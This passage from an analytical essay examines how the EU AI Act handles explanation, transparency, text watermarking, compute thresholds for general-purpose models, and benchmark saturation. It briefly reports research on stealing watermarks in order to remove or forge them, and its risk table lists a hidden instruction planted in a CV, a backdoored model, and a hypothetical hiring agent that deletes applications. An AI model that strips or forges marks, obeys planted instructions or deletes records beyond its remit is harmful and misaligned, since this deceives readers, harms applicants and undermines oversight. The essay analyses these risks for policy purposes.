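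The AI Act's provisions on explanation are weak because Article 13 is qualified by "where applicable" and Article 86 can be read as requiring an explanation of the decision but not of why the model produced its output. The absence of the word "explainability" is not the cause. The Expert Group used the word and still asked for explanations only "to the extent possible". The GDPR provision doesn't contain it, yet the Court of Justice drew a firm duty from that provision and refused to accept complexity as an excuse. A court, or the Commission in its guidelines, could still interpret "main elements" in Article 86 to include the factors that drove that output.

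That reading would expose the measurement gap. Anyone can judge whether an explanatory letter is clear. Testers can measure whether it is true for a classifier with known inputs, and for a generative tool that gives fixed answers to deliberate changes in its input, but nobody has a general test of whether a free-form explanation matches what produced the output. The legal difficulty would be greatest under the GDPR, which requires more than a plausible explanation. Dun & Bradstreet at least had a formula that an expert could compare with its explanation.

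The articles name no method, so outdated detail is hardly a problem here. The scope gap is wider, because Article 86 places the duty on the employer, which usually knows least about the system. The screening firm has the instructions and test results, and the model's developer has the internal numbers. The developer must give the firm some documentation, but Article 86 does not require it to explain an individual output. An employer can rely less on both companies by having a recruiter read the application and record her own reasons before she sees the tool's. Recruiters also misjudge their own motives, but the applicant can at least question the person who made the decision.

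## Transparency: one word for several duties

In EU documents, explaining a single decision is only a small part of transparency. An employer who buys a CV-screening tool may want to know its limits, a job applicant may want to know whether a person or a machine wrote to her, and a novelist may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her books. All three want transparency, but under the AI Act they would rely on different articles and turn to different companies.

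### The meanings of 2019 and 2020

The Expert Group's 2019 guidelines divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means that developers document the data and the steps behind a system's decisions, so that someone can later trace an error to its source. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with AI and what it can and can't do. The group also wanted people to be able to deal with a human instead where fundamental rights required it.

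Hamon and colleagues divided transparency into three levels: implementation, specifications and interpretability. Most open-source models from researchers were transparent in their implementation, because anyone could inspect the parameters. Research papers usually supplied part of the specifications, which should ideally be detailed enough to rebuild the model from scratch. Interpretability includes showing that a model respects values such as fairness, and AI systems generally did not reach this level.

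A developer can achieve one level of transparency and miss the others. Anyone who downloads an open generative model has all of its billions of parameters, but these don't show what text the developer used for training or why the model ranks one applicant above another. To improve specifications, Hamon and colleagues pointed to documentation templates, including one that describes a training dataset under seven headings, from the reason for creating it to the plans for maintaining it. A firm could fill this in for several thousand labelled job applications, but would find it much harder to do so for a large part of the web.

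All three levels concern the system itself. None of them concerns a text or picture after it has left the system.

### How the AI Act divides the word

| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they produce | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | Instructions for use | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
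| Article 50(1) | Provider of a system that interacts with people | The person it interacts with | A notice that this is AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Provider of a system that generates content | Anyone who checks the content | Machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Article 50(4) | Deployer that publishes deepfakes or certain texts | The audience | A visible label | 2 August 2026 |
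| Article 53(1)(a) | Provider of a general-purpose model | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models |
| Article 53(1)(b) | Provider of a general-purpose model | Companies that build systems on it | Documentation for integration | As above |
| Article 53(1)(d) | Provider of a general-purpose model | The public | Summary of the training content | As above |

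The instructions under Article 13 must cover the system's intended purpose, its declared accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the measures for human oversight. For the CV classifier, the screening firm could write most of this from its own records. It might state that it trained the tool on applications for warehouse jobs and that the tool is less reliable for office jobs. The firm that sells the generative version has to describe the limits of a model that another company built and may replace. Much of what this firm knows about the model comes from the developer's documentation under Article 53, so a gap there is likely to reappear in the instructions it gives the employer.

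Job applicants do not receive these instructions, but Article 26 requires the employer to tell them that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. Article 12 covers traceability separately and requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Both articles will apply to hiring tools from December 2027.

Article 50 covers many more products because it doesn't depend on high-risk status. A chatbot that sells shoes and a hiring agent that writes to candidates must both identify themselves as AI unless this is obvious from the circumstances. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports the Commission's view that agents are not a separate category under the Act, and that the transparency rules apply to agents intended to interact with people or generate content.

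The marking duty in Article 50(2) does not apply to the classifier version of the screening tool, because a score is not synthetic text. The generative version writes assessments, which fall within the article's wording unless an exception applies. One exception covers tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input, but that is difficult to claim for a tool that turns a four-page CV into two paragraphs.

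### Marks in files and marks in words

Providers mainly use two kinds of mark. One is metadata, a note attached to a file. According to *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude adds a digitally signed note to image files using C2PA, an open standard that camera manufacturers also use. The signature can reveal tampering with the note, but it can't prevent someone from removing the note. A screenshot, for example, creates a new file without it. Text copied from a chat window has no file to carry metadata.

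The other kind is a watermark, which is part of the content itself. A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word, such as "reliable" and "dependable" in a CV summary, and normally picks one at random. With a watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. A reader notices nothing, but a detector with the key can check whether the choices in a text match the key more often than they would by chance.

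A simplified example shows why the length of the text matters. Suppose the key marks half of the possible tokens (words or parts of words) at every step, with a different half each time. Ordinary text then contains about 50% marked tokens. Assume watermarked text contains 60%, and the tester allows false alarms on at most one in 1,000 ordinary texts.

| Length of text | Marked tokens needed for an alarm | Watermarked texts detected |
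|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 37 | 3% |
| 200 tokens | 123 | 36% |
| 400 tokens | 232 | 81% |
| 800 tokens | 445 | 99% |

Real watermarks can be stronger than this one, but rewriting the text weakens them too. If a user rewrites half of an 800-token text, the share of marked tokens falls to about 55% and the detection rate to about 37%. Halving the strength of the signal roughly quadruples the amount of text needed to detect it.

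Watermarks are also weak where the model has little choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only one next word is right, and says that code generally carries a weaker watermark for the same reason. A CV summary full of names, dates and employers would have a similar problem.

In studies of earlier text watermarks, deliberate attacks did more damage than paraphrasing. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues found in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) that a watermark could survive strong paraphrasing by people, but that the detector then needed 800 tokens on average, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Nikola Jovanović and colleagues spent less than $50 to learn enough about a watermark to remove or forge it, with an average success rate above 80%. Forgery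 may be the more serious problem, because it can make a text appear to come from a model that never produced it.

Anthropic adopted a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text watermark. Anthropic reports that Google DeepMind used SynthID-Text on part of its Gemini traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings, and that people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make the text worse, but these results don't measure how often the detector is wrong, and Anthropic's article gives no error rates.

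Even a correct detection shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release drafted by a person could test positive after Claude had cleaned it up. Two days later, Anthropic replied to such concerns that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's own words to detect. A translation by Claude does carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word, although all the ideas may be the human author's.

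A negative result proves even less, because the text may be too short, somebody may have rewritten it, or another company's model may have produced it with a different key. Checking a text with every company's detector also raises the chance of a false alarm. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag one human text in 1,000, and their errors are independent, about 2% of human texts will set off at least one of them.

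### The code of practice and the guidelines

Article 50(2) requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Tech Policy Press explains that the code of practice on marking combines several techniques because no single one currently meets all four requirements.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes how six independent experts wrote the code over three rounds of consultation. The final version appeared on 10 June 2026. Its first section covers providers, who mark content, and its second covers deployers, who label deepfakes and AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. A publisher doesn't have to label such a text if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

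According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, providers generally need at least two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark. One layer is enough for free-form text, which can't carry metadata, and text under 200 tokens needs no watermark. Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge. An early draft of the code would have made deployers distinguish fully AI-generated content from AI-assisted content. The final code dropped that classification but offers separate optional icons for the two.

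The 200-token limit, roughly 150 words, was a compromise over text quality. Uuk reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said watermarks harm quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the limit with major providers. The limit exempts most social media posts and product reviews, where a lot of deceptive text appears. Watermarks would work badly there anyway, so a stricter rule might have achieved little.

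The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate on 8 and 9 July. Around 190 organisations had signed it by August. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show that they comply in another way. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* warns that these companies may have to compare their measures with the code's and should expect more questions from authorities.

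The European Commission approved the guidelines' content less than two weeks before Article 50 took effect. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

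Providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their systems' output. The European Union justified the four extra months in the 2026 amendment as time to adapt without disrupting the market. The extension applied only to marking, so the same providers had to identify their chatbots as AI from August. Content that was available before 2 August needs no mark.

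Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But on the day of the deadline, the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 pointed out in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that the EU was still working on common technical standards for marking and detailed rules for detection. Under the code, providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable, for instance through a shared detection service. Until then, a journalist checking a suspicious text may have to try one company's detector after another.

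### What model developers disclose

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write for authorities, for companies that build on the model, and for the public. Authorities can request the fullest version, which covers the model's design, training process and data, the computing power used, and evaluation results. Companies get what they need to integrate the model and understand its limits. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters and basic details public, are exempt from the documentation for authorities and companies unless the model has systemic risk.

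The public gets a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, for which the Commission published a template in July 2025. A developer names the large public datasets it used, describes other sources in general terms, and lists the top web domains it collected text from (for most companies, the top 10% by amount of content). A novelist could learn from the summary that the developer had collected text from a large online library. If her stories appeared only on her own small website, the summary would probably not mention that site.

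Under Recital 107, the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to exercise their rights. Traceability in the 2019 guidelines was instead meant to help find the cause of a bad decision. A list of domains is little help with that, since a rejected applicant can't work out from it why the model marks down career breaks.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored major developers out of 100 on what they make public about their models. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models and what effects this had.

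The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change. The 2025 index used new indicators and included companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, so part of the fall comes from a harder test and a different group of companies. The low score for training data is more informative, since Article 53 had applied to new models for some months when the index came out in December 2025. But developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission could not fine anyone under Article 53 before August 2026. A public index also can't measure what developers tell authorities in confidence. Still, the index shows that a legal duty to disclose had not yet made openness about training data normal.

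IBM's score suggests that commercial secrecy is an obstacle companies can overcome. But a company that mainly sells to other businesses may gain more from openness than one that could be sued over its training data.

### How much of the old meaning survived

Communication carried over most fully into binding law. It was a voluntary recommendation in 2019, and now any provider of a chatbot can be fined for hiding that it is a machine, though Article 50 omits the earlier option of talking to a human. Traceability also became binding, but mainly for high-risk systems, and its records are mostly for companies and authorities. Interpretability carried over least, since a provider can perform every duty in the table of transparency provisions without anyone being able to explain why its model produced a particular output.

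The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required deployers to disclose deepfakes, but it did not require machine-readable marks on generated content in general. Legislators added the marking duty after generative models had come into wide use. This counts as updating because the duty addresses a risk that the earlier documents hardly mentioned. The same is true of the training summary, although it serves copyright more than traceability.

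The weakening of interpretability, however, is a loss of content, which the shared label "transparency" makes easy to overlook. One can argue in the legislators' defence that nobody could deliver interpretability in 2020, and that a notice authorities can enforce is worth more than a principle developers ignore. That is a good reason not to demand full interpretability from every chatbot, but marks and summaries are still no substitute for it, because they provide different information.

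The measurement gap is smaller for transparency than for the other terms. An authority can check in a minute whether a chatbot identifies itself as AI. Judging whether a training summary is "sufficiently detailed" is harder, but the template helps. Marking is easier to test than the accuracy of a written assessment, because the tester knows which texts the model generated and can count the detector's mistakes. Article 50 doesn't specify how many mistakes are acceptable, but a standard could.

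The scope gap is harder to close. Article 50(2) binds the provider of the system, but a text watermark has to be added while the model generates the text, and often only the model's developer controls that step. The Commission acknowledges that the duty does not directly bind model developers and invites them to sign the code anyway. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that the company signed as a provider of both models and systems. A screening firm whose supplier has not signed may have to add a weaker mark afterwards or change supplier. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the watermark, and a person planning to deceive others would do so.

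Article 50 contains little that can become outdated, because it names no marking technique. Details such as the 200-token limit are in the code, which the AI Office plans to review at least every two years. The exception for chatbots that are "obviously" AI changes in scope without any amendment. For example, a fluent voice on the telephone now needs a notice that a stilted customer-service bot may not have needed in 2019.

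## The terms added for general-purpose models

The EU already used the terms "accuracy", "robustness", "explainability" and "transparency" before legislators had to decide how to treat general-purpose models. The terms for those models came later and changed from draft to draft.

### From "foundation model" to "general-purpose AI model"

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI systems broadly enough to include software that generates content, but it tied most duties to a system's intended purpose. A company that trained a large language model and sold access to it without naming a use would therefore have had few obligations.

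The Council's position of December 2022 used "general purpose AI system" for a system that its provider intends for widely applicable functions such as translation or speech recognition. The Council wanted the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements should apply to such systems. In June 2023 Parliament added "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks. Parliament's text would have required developers of foundation models to achieve appropriate levels of interpretability, among other properties, so part of the older vocabulary would have applied to models directly. Parliament also used "generative AI" for systems meant to produce text, images, audio or video, and proposed extra duties for developers of the foundation models behind them.

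The final Act uses "general-purpose AI model" where Parliament's text used "foundation model", and keeps "general-purpose AI system" for a system built on such a model. "Generative AI" remains in the recitals.

Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues (2026) compared these terms across the drafts and concluded that a definition of "foundation model" should rest on general capabilities, assessed with standardised evaluations. They saw less need to define generative AI separately, because a definition of AI system that lists "content" among the outputs already covers it. They also pointed out that not all generative AI uses a foundation model. The Act follows only part of the first recommendation, since it refers to generality but does not specify an evaluation.

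### When a model counts as general-purpose

Article 3(63) requires that a general-purpose AI model show significant generality, perform a wide range of tasks competently, and be able to become part of many different systems. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data with self-supervision as a typical feature. It excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release.

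The AI Act does not specify how many tasks make a "wide range". The European Commission wrote in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that a precise list of tasks and capabilities was not feasible, and it chose a criterion that is easier to check. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

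Developers can estimate the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of text:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. The Commission describes 10^23 operations as typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By this formula, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

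The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft set a threshold of 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). By July the Commission had raised it to 10^23, explaining that the smaller models among its original examples came from academic and non-profit groups that had trained them only for research. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 as the current figure in July 2026.

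The Commission accepts that the criterion can wrongly include or exclude a model. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 operations, but a smaller model is if it can competently do many different things. The legal test is still generality, but most companies can rely on the number instead of arguing about whether their model is general enough.

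### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have additional duties under Article 55. A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A systemic risk is a risk specific to such capabilities that significantly affects the EU market because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

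The bar moves with the technology, and the European Commission states in its guidelines that it has no fixed level of capability in mind. This keeps the definition current without an amendment, but it also means a model can fall below the bar without becoming less capable. A model that could help somebody carry out a cyberattack when it was released in 2024 can still do so in 2027, even if it no longer ranks among the most advanced. In a question-and-answer document, the Commission gives possible "societal adaptation" to more capable AI as one reason for a changing list of models. That is a good reason to drop an old model only if defences have improved.

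The Commission can measure capabilities with benchmarks and other tools, but under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The threshold applies to total operations, however fast they are performed. A data centre that performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second reaches it in about 29 days, and one a tenth as fast reaches it in about 290 days, but the presumption covers the resulting models in both cases.

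The table applies the formula to three models. The first is an example from the guidelines, described in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Below both thresholds |
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | Above 10^23 only |
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Above both thresholds |

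The two larger models have the same number of parameters, and their abilities may differ little, but only the developer of the third has to notify the Commission. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* sets a deadline of two weeks after the developer reaches the threshold or learns that it will. Because companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts. Developers also have to count any later training. If the company with the second model trains it on another two trillion tokens, the total rises to 1.02 × 10^25.

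A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't count as grounds for rebuttal, because the risk still exists even if the developer keeps it under control. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria in Annex XIII. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

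### Pressure to raise the threshold

By mid-2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and could not rule out another 22. It estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and that xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, took about twenty times as many.

The number must be considerably higher today. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated from past trends and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26, ten times the EU threshold, by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

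These counts are rough because many developers don't publish how much computation they used. Epoch AI often has to infer it from benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. This is less of a problem for the Commission, which can get the numbers from the developers.

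The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose models assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The assumption was still reasonable in mid-2025, when the 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from twelve developers. It becomes less reasonable as companies well behind the leaders pass 10^25 FLOP.

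*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has no such commercial interest, also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act and planned to brief governments in September 2025. By April 2026, it had not committed to a delegated act, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The 2026 amendment did not change the threshold, which remains 10^25 in the official text as consolidated on 27 July 2026.

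There is a reasonable case for keeping the compute threshold. Training compute is a single number that developers know before a model exists, when its capabilities can't yet be tested. It also correlates with performance. The threshold only creates a presumption, which a company can rebut if its model is unremarkable. However, the Commission may never hear about a powerful model below the threshold.

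A higher threshold would also misclassify some models. Epoch AI gave numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models it listed, and only two of those were above 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded many models that were no longer near the frontier, as critics of the current threshold want. But it would also have excluded GPT-4.5, estimated at 6.4 × 10^25, in the year OpenAI launched it.

### Computation after training

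The threshold was a better guide to capability when developers improved models mostly through larger initial training runs. They now also use a great deal of computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, and for letting the finished model reason at length before it answers.

Under recital 111, training computation includes the work developers do before deployment to improve a model, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Reinforcement learning before release should therefore count towards the 10^25 threshold, but the simple formula leaves it out. A developer that applies the formula only to its initial run will report too little computation. Outsiders find the total even harder to estimate. Epoch AI, for example, gave no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 because their benchmark scores partly reflect the computation they use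 when answering.

Computation at the time of use does not count. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 10^14 operations, and one preceded by 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as many. The extra reasoning may produce a far better answer to a hard problem, but it does not change the model's legal position.

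LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists more efficient training and distillation as further problems with a compute threshold. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that it acquires some of the larger model's abilities at lower cost. The European Commission accepts that models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

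Raising the threshold would exempt more of these models. The Commission's power to designate individual models is the better remedy, but it depends on somebody noticing the model and having the means to test it. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre published a set of external studies on other ways to classify models, as input for future policy (JRC, 2025). In one of the Centre's reports on the subject, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommended using a capability threshold to decide which models need the most rigorous and expensive safety tests. This would fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities better than a count of operations, but it could only be applied later, because a model can't be tested before it exists.

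*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume that powerful models they never sell are outside the Act. The Commission's guidelines partly support this. They treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for a product it supplies to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that only helps the company's own researchers is harder to fit into either description.

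### A hiring tool built on another company's model

The general-purpose rules and the high-risk rules can both apply when a company builds a sensitive product on someone else's model. Sometimes the same model could power either an exempt tool or a high-risk one, depending on its instructions. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidelines would allow an exemption for a tool that turns a recruiter's list of required skills into a job description, but a tool that generates the required qualifications itself would be high-risk.

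*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines what the provider of such a product would have to prove. The team, made up of academics in Pisa and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, considered a system that uses another company's language model, without further training, to extract information from CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. The team broke Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV down into 94 checklist items, then wrote 488 questions to help developers and compliance staff collect evidence for them.

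The provider can answer many of the questions by testing the system from outside, for instance by making counterfactual changes to a CV or comparing groups of applicants. With an open model, it can also look inside the model to analyse which parts of the input influenced the score, and run its own regression tests when the model changes. With a closed model, it has to rely on the developer's documentation for much of this, and must answer no to the question of whether it can see the whole computation, including the steps performed by other companies' components.

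The documentation rules do not close this gap. Punzi and colleagues point out that the screening firm must show that its product complies, but the developer has to give it only part of the documentation meant for authorities. That part leaves out, for example, the reasons for important design choices. Signing the code of practice changes little, because its documentation form divides the information in largely the same way.

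Article 25(4) requires the two companies to specify the necessary information and technical access in a written agreement. A large bank may be able to negotiate one, but a small screening firm that buys access on standard terms probably can't. Developers can also refuse some requests by invoking trade secrets.

Punzi and colleagues deliberately chose a hard case and did not measure how often real providers fail to get the evidence they need. Their work shows where the law depends on information from the model's developer, but it does not show that compliance is impossible. That information matters least for accuracy, which the firm can test on its own task, and much more for explanations and training data.

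If the firm retrained the model to gain more control, it would be unlikely to become the provider of a general-purpose model itself. The Commission's indicative criterion is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the larger 100-billion-parameter model in the table, that threshold is 4 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens of job applications would take about 6 × 10^19, or roughly one part in 67,000 of the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion. The criterion spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it also means that a change can matter a great deal to applicants without making anyone a new model provider.

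### Which risks the older terms reach

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich worked out which dangers the high-risk requirements address. They split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements. Four raters classified each one, and judged that 27 dealt directly with risks specific to AI, 40 concerned processes and 20 concerned documents. The researchers used the text and the raters' comments to derive a list of 40 risk sources, such as unrepresentative data, automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily) and data poisoning.

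The raters agreed least about which requirements were specific to AI. All four had engineering backgrounds and worked for the same institution, and lawyers might have drawn the boundaries differently. The list is still useful because each entry refers to a particular provision. Schnitzer and colleagues did not compare it with the risks of generative models or agents, but it can be applied to a hiring agent that reads CVs and writes to applicants.

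| What goes wrong | Closest entry in the list | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A CV contains a hidden instruction to the model | Adversarial input | Well |
| A recruiter trusts a fluent but poor assessment | Automation bias | Well |
| The model invents a previous job | Insufficient accuracy | Well, but measuring it is difficult |
| The purchased model contains a backdoor | Model poisoning | Well, but the screening firm can rarely check |
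| The supplier's new model version treats CVs differently | Lack of robustness | Partly |
| The agent sends 300 wrong rejections in a minute | No way to stop the system | Partly, since a stop button may come too late |
| The agent deletes applications to clear a backlog | None | Only through the general duty to manage risks |

The older terms cover more than their origins suggest, especially where a person misuses or overtrusts the system. They are weakest where a system does something nobody instructed it to do. Schnitzer and colleagues found no explicit requirement on emergent behaviour (conduct or abilities that developers did not plan), model explainability, or distribution shift (when the data in use come to differ from the training data). The list does include uninterpretable output, which matches the Act's use of "interpret" rather than "explain".

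Data is the largest subject in the list, with 11 of the 27 AI-specific requirements coming from Article 10, on data governance. If development does not involve training a model, Article 10(6) applies the data rules only to test data, so the article has limited force when the screening firm has not trained the model. Punzi and colleagues therefore ask about the origin and quality of the firm's test CVs. The firm would be unable to examine the text its supplier used for training even if building on a trained model counted as training, as one could argue it does.

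Article 9 partly fills the gaps by requiring providers to identify all known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider can foresee that an agent with permission to delete files might delete applications. But Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through system design or by supplying technical information. A screening firm could argue that this excludes a risk that only retraining the model would reduce. An authority could answer that choosing another model is also a design decision.

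Responsibility for a bias is harder to assign when many products share it. Suppose fifty screening firms build on a model that slightly marks down applicants with career breaks. Each firm's test may show an effect too small to act on, while an applicant with a career break meets the same disadvantage at one employer after another. Each firm answers only for its own tool. The systemic-risk rules may not apply to the model's developer either, because they cover risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a much weaker model can have the same bias. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study in the Joint Research Centre's collection, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, so that risks of this kind could count as systemic. Such a measure would bring the developer, which is best able to correct the bias, under the rules, but only after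 enough people were using its model.

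## How long terms, thresholds and tests stay usable

It is hard to measure how quickly AI law goes out of date, because a measurement needs a start date and an end date, and people often disagree about the end date.

### Four dates to record

For each term, threshold or test, a researcher could record four dates. The table uses the accuracy requirement for hiring tools as an example.

| Date | What to look for | Accuracy in hiring tools |
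|---|---|---|
| First use | The earliest EU document in the series that treats the item as something AI systems should have | December 2018, as part of robustness |
| Enactment | The day the legislators adopted the law | 13 June 2024 |
| Application | The day from which companies must comply | 2 December 2027 |
| First documented misfit | The earliest publication describing a real product that the item does not fit | Disputed |

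The EU adopted the AI Act five years and two months after the Expert Group's final guidelines of 8 April 2019. The accuracy requirement will apply to hiring tools three and a half years after that, about eight years and eight months after the guidelines. The computing threshold for the most capable general-purpose models applied sooner, less than fourteen months after the Act's adoption.

Official documents settle every date except when a term stopped fitting the technology. The Commission's April 2021 proposal, for example, tied most duties to a system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. Rangone and Megale, in *Risks Without Rights?*, write that obsolescence had "already materialised in 2021" with the spread of large language models. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, dates it to late 2022, when ChatGPT and similar products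 spread rapidly. The proposal's approach therefore lasted less than nine months by the first account and about nineteen months by the second. Both dates fall before the Act became law, so the legislators had time to add rules for general-purpose models.

Researchers can date a misfit between a rule and a technology from when the technology exists, when many people use it, or when somebody shows that the rule fails to deal with it. More fundamentally, they disagree about what failure means. Favaretto Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, calls a rule obsolete when changed circumstances undermine its assumptions and make it less likely to have mainly desirable effects. This can happen because people stop obeying the rule, because it no longer achieves its aim, because the aim no longer matters, or because the rule starts to do harm.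 Researchers can count violations, but deciding which effects are desirable requires a value judgement. Whether having 33 models above the computing threshold in mid-2025 was a misfit depends on whether legislators wanted to cover a handful of leading models or every model that might be dangerous.

A researcher should record a range of dates for when each item stopped fitting the technology, and state the test behind each date. The calculation should also include items that still work, because a study that counts only failures will make the law look shorter-lived than it is. Suppose three of five rules fail after one, two and three years, and the other two still work after six. The failed rules lasted two years on average, but three of the five rules lasted at least three years.

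Favaretto Salvador's review covers 62 legal works from 1930 to 2024, but it does not measure how long definitions last or how the vocabulary of AI policy changes. It offers no measurable indicators of obsolescence and calls for further research to develop them. Its publication counts (12 works before 2000 and 50 since) show growing interest in the subject but are not evidence that rules now fail sooner.

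### The short life of benchmarks

It is easier to tell when a benchmark has gone out of date than when a legal term has, because developers publish their benchmark scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. It calls a benchmark saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models and their scores are close to the highest anyone has achieved.

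Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and n is the number of test questions, then

uncertainty = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = exp(−(gap / uncertainty)²)

If the best model scores 90% on a benchmark with 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%, the uncertainty is about 4.4 percentage points. The two-point gap could therefore easily be noise, and the saturation index is 0.82. If the fifth-best model scored 80%, the index would fall to 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

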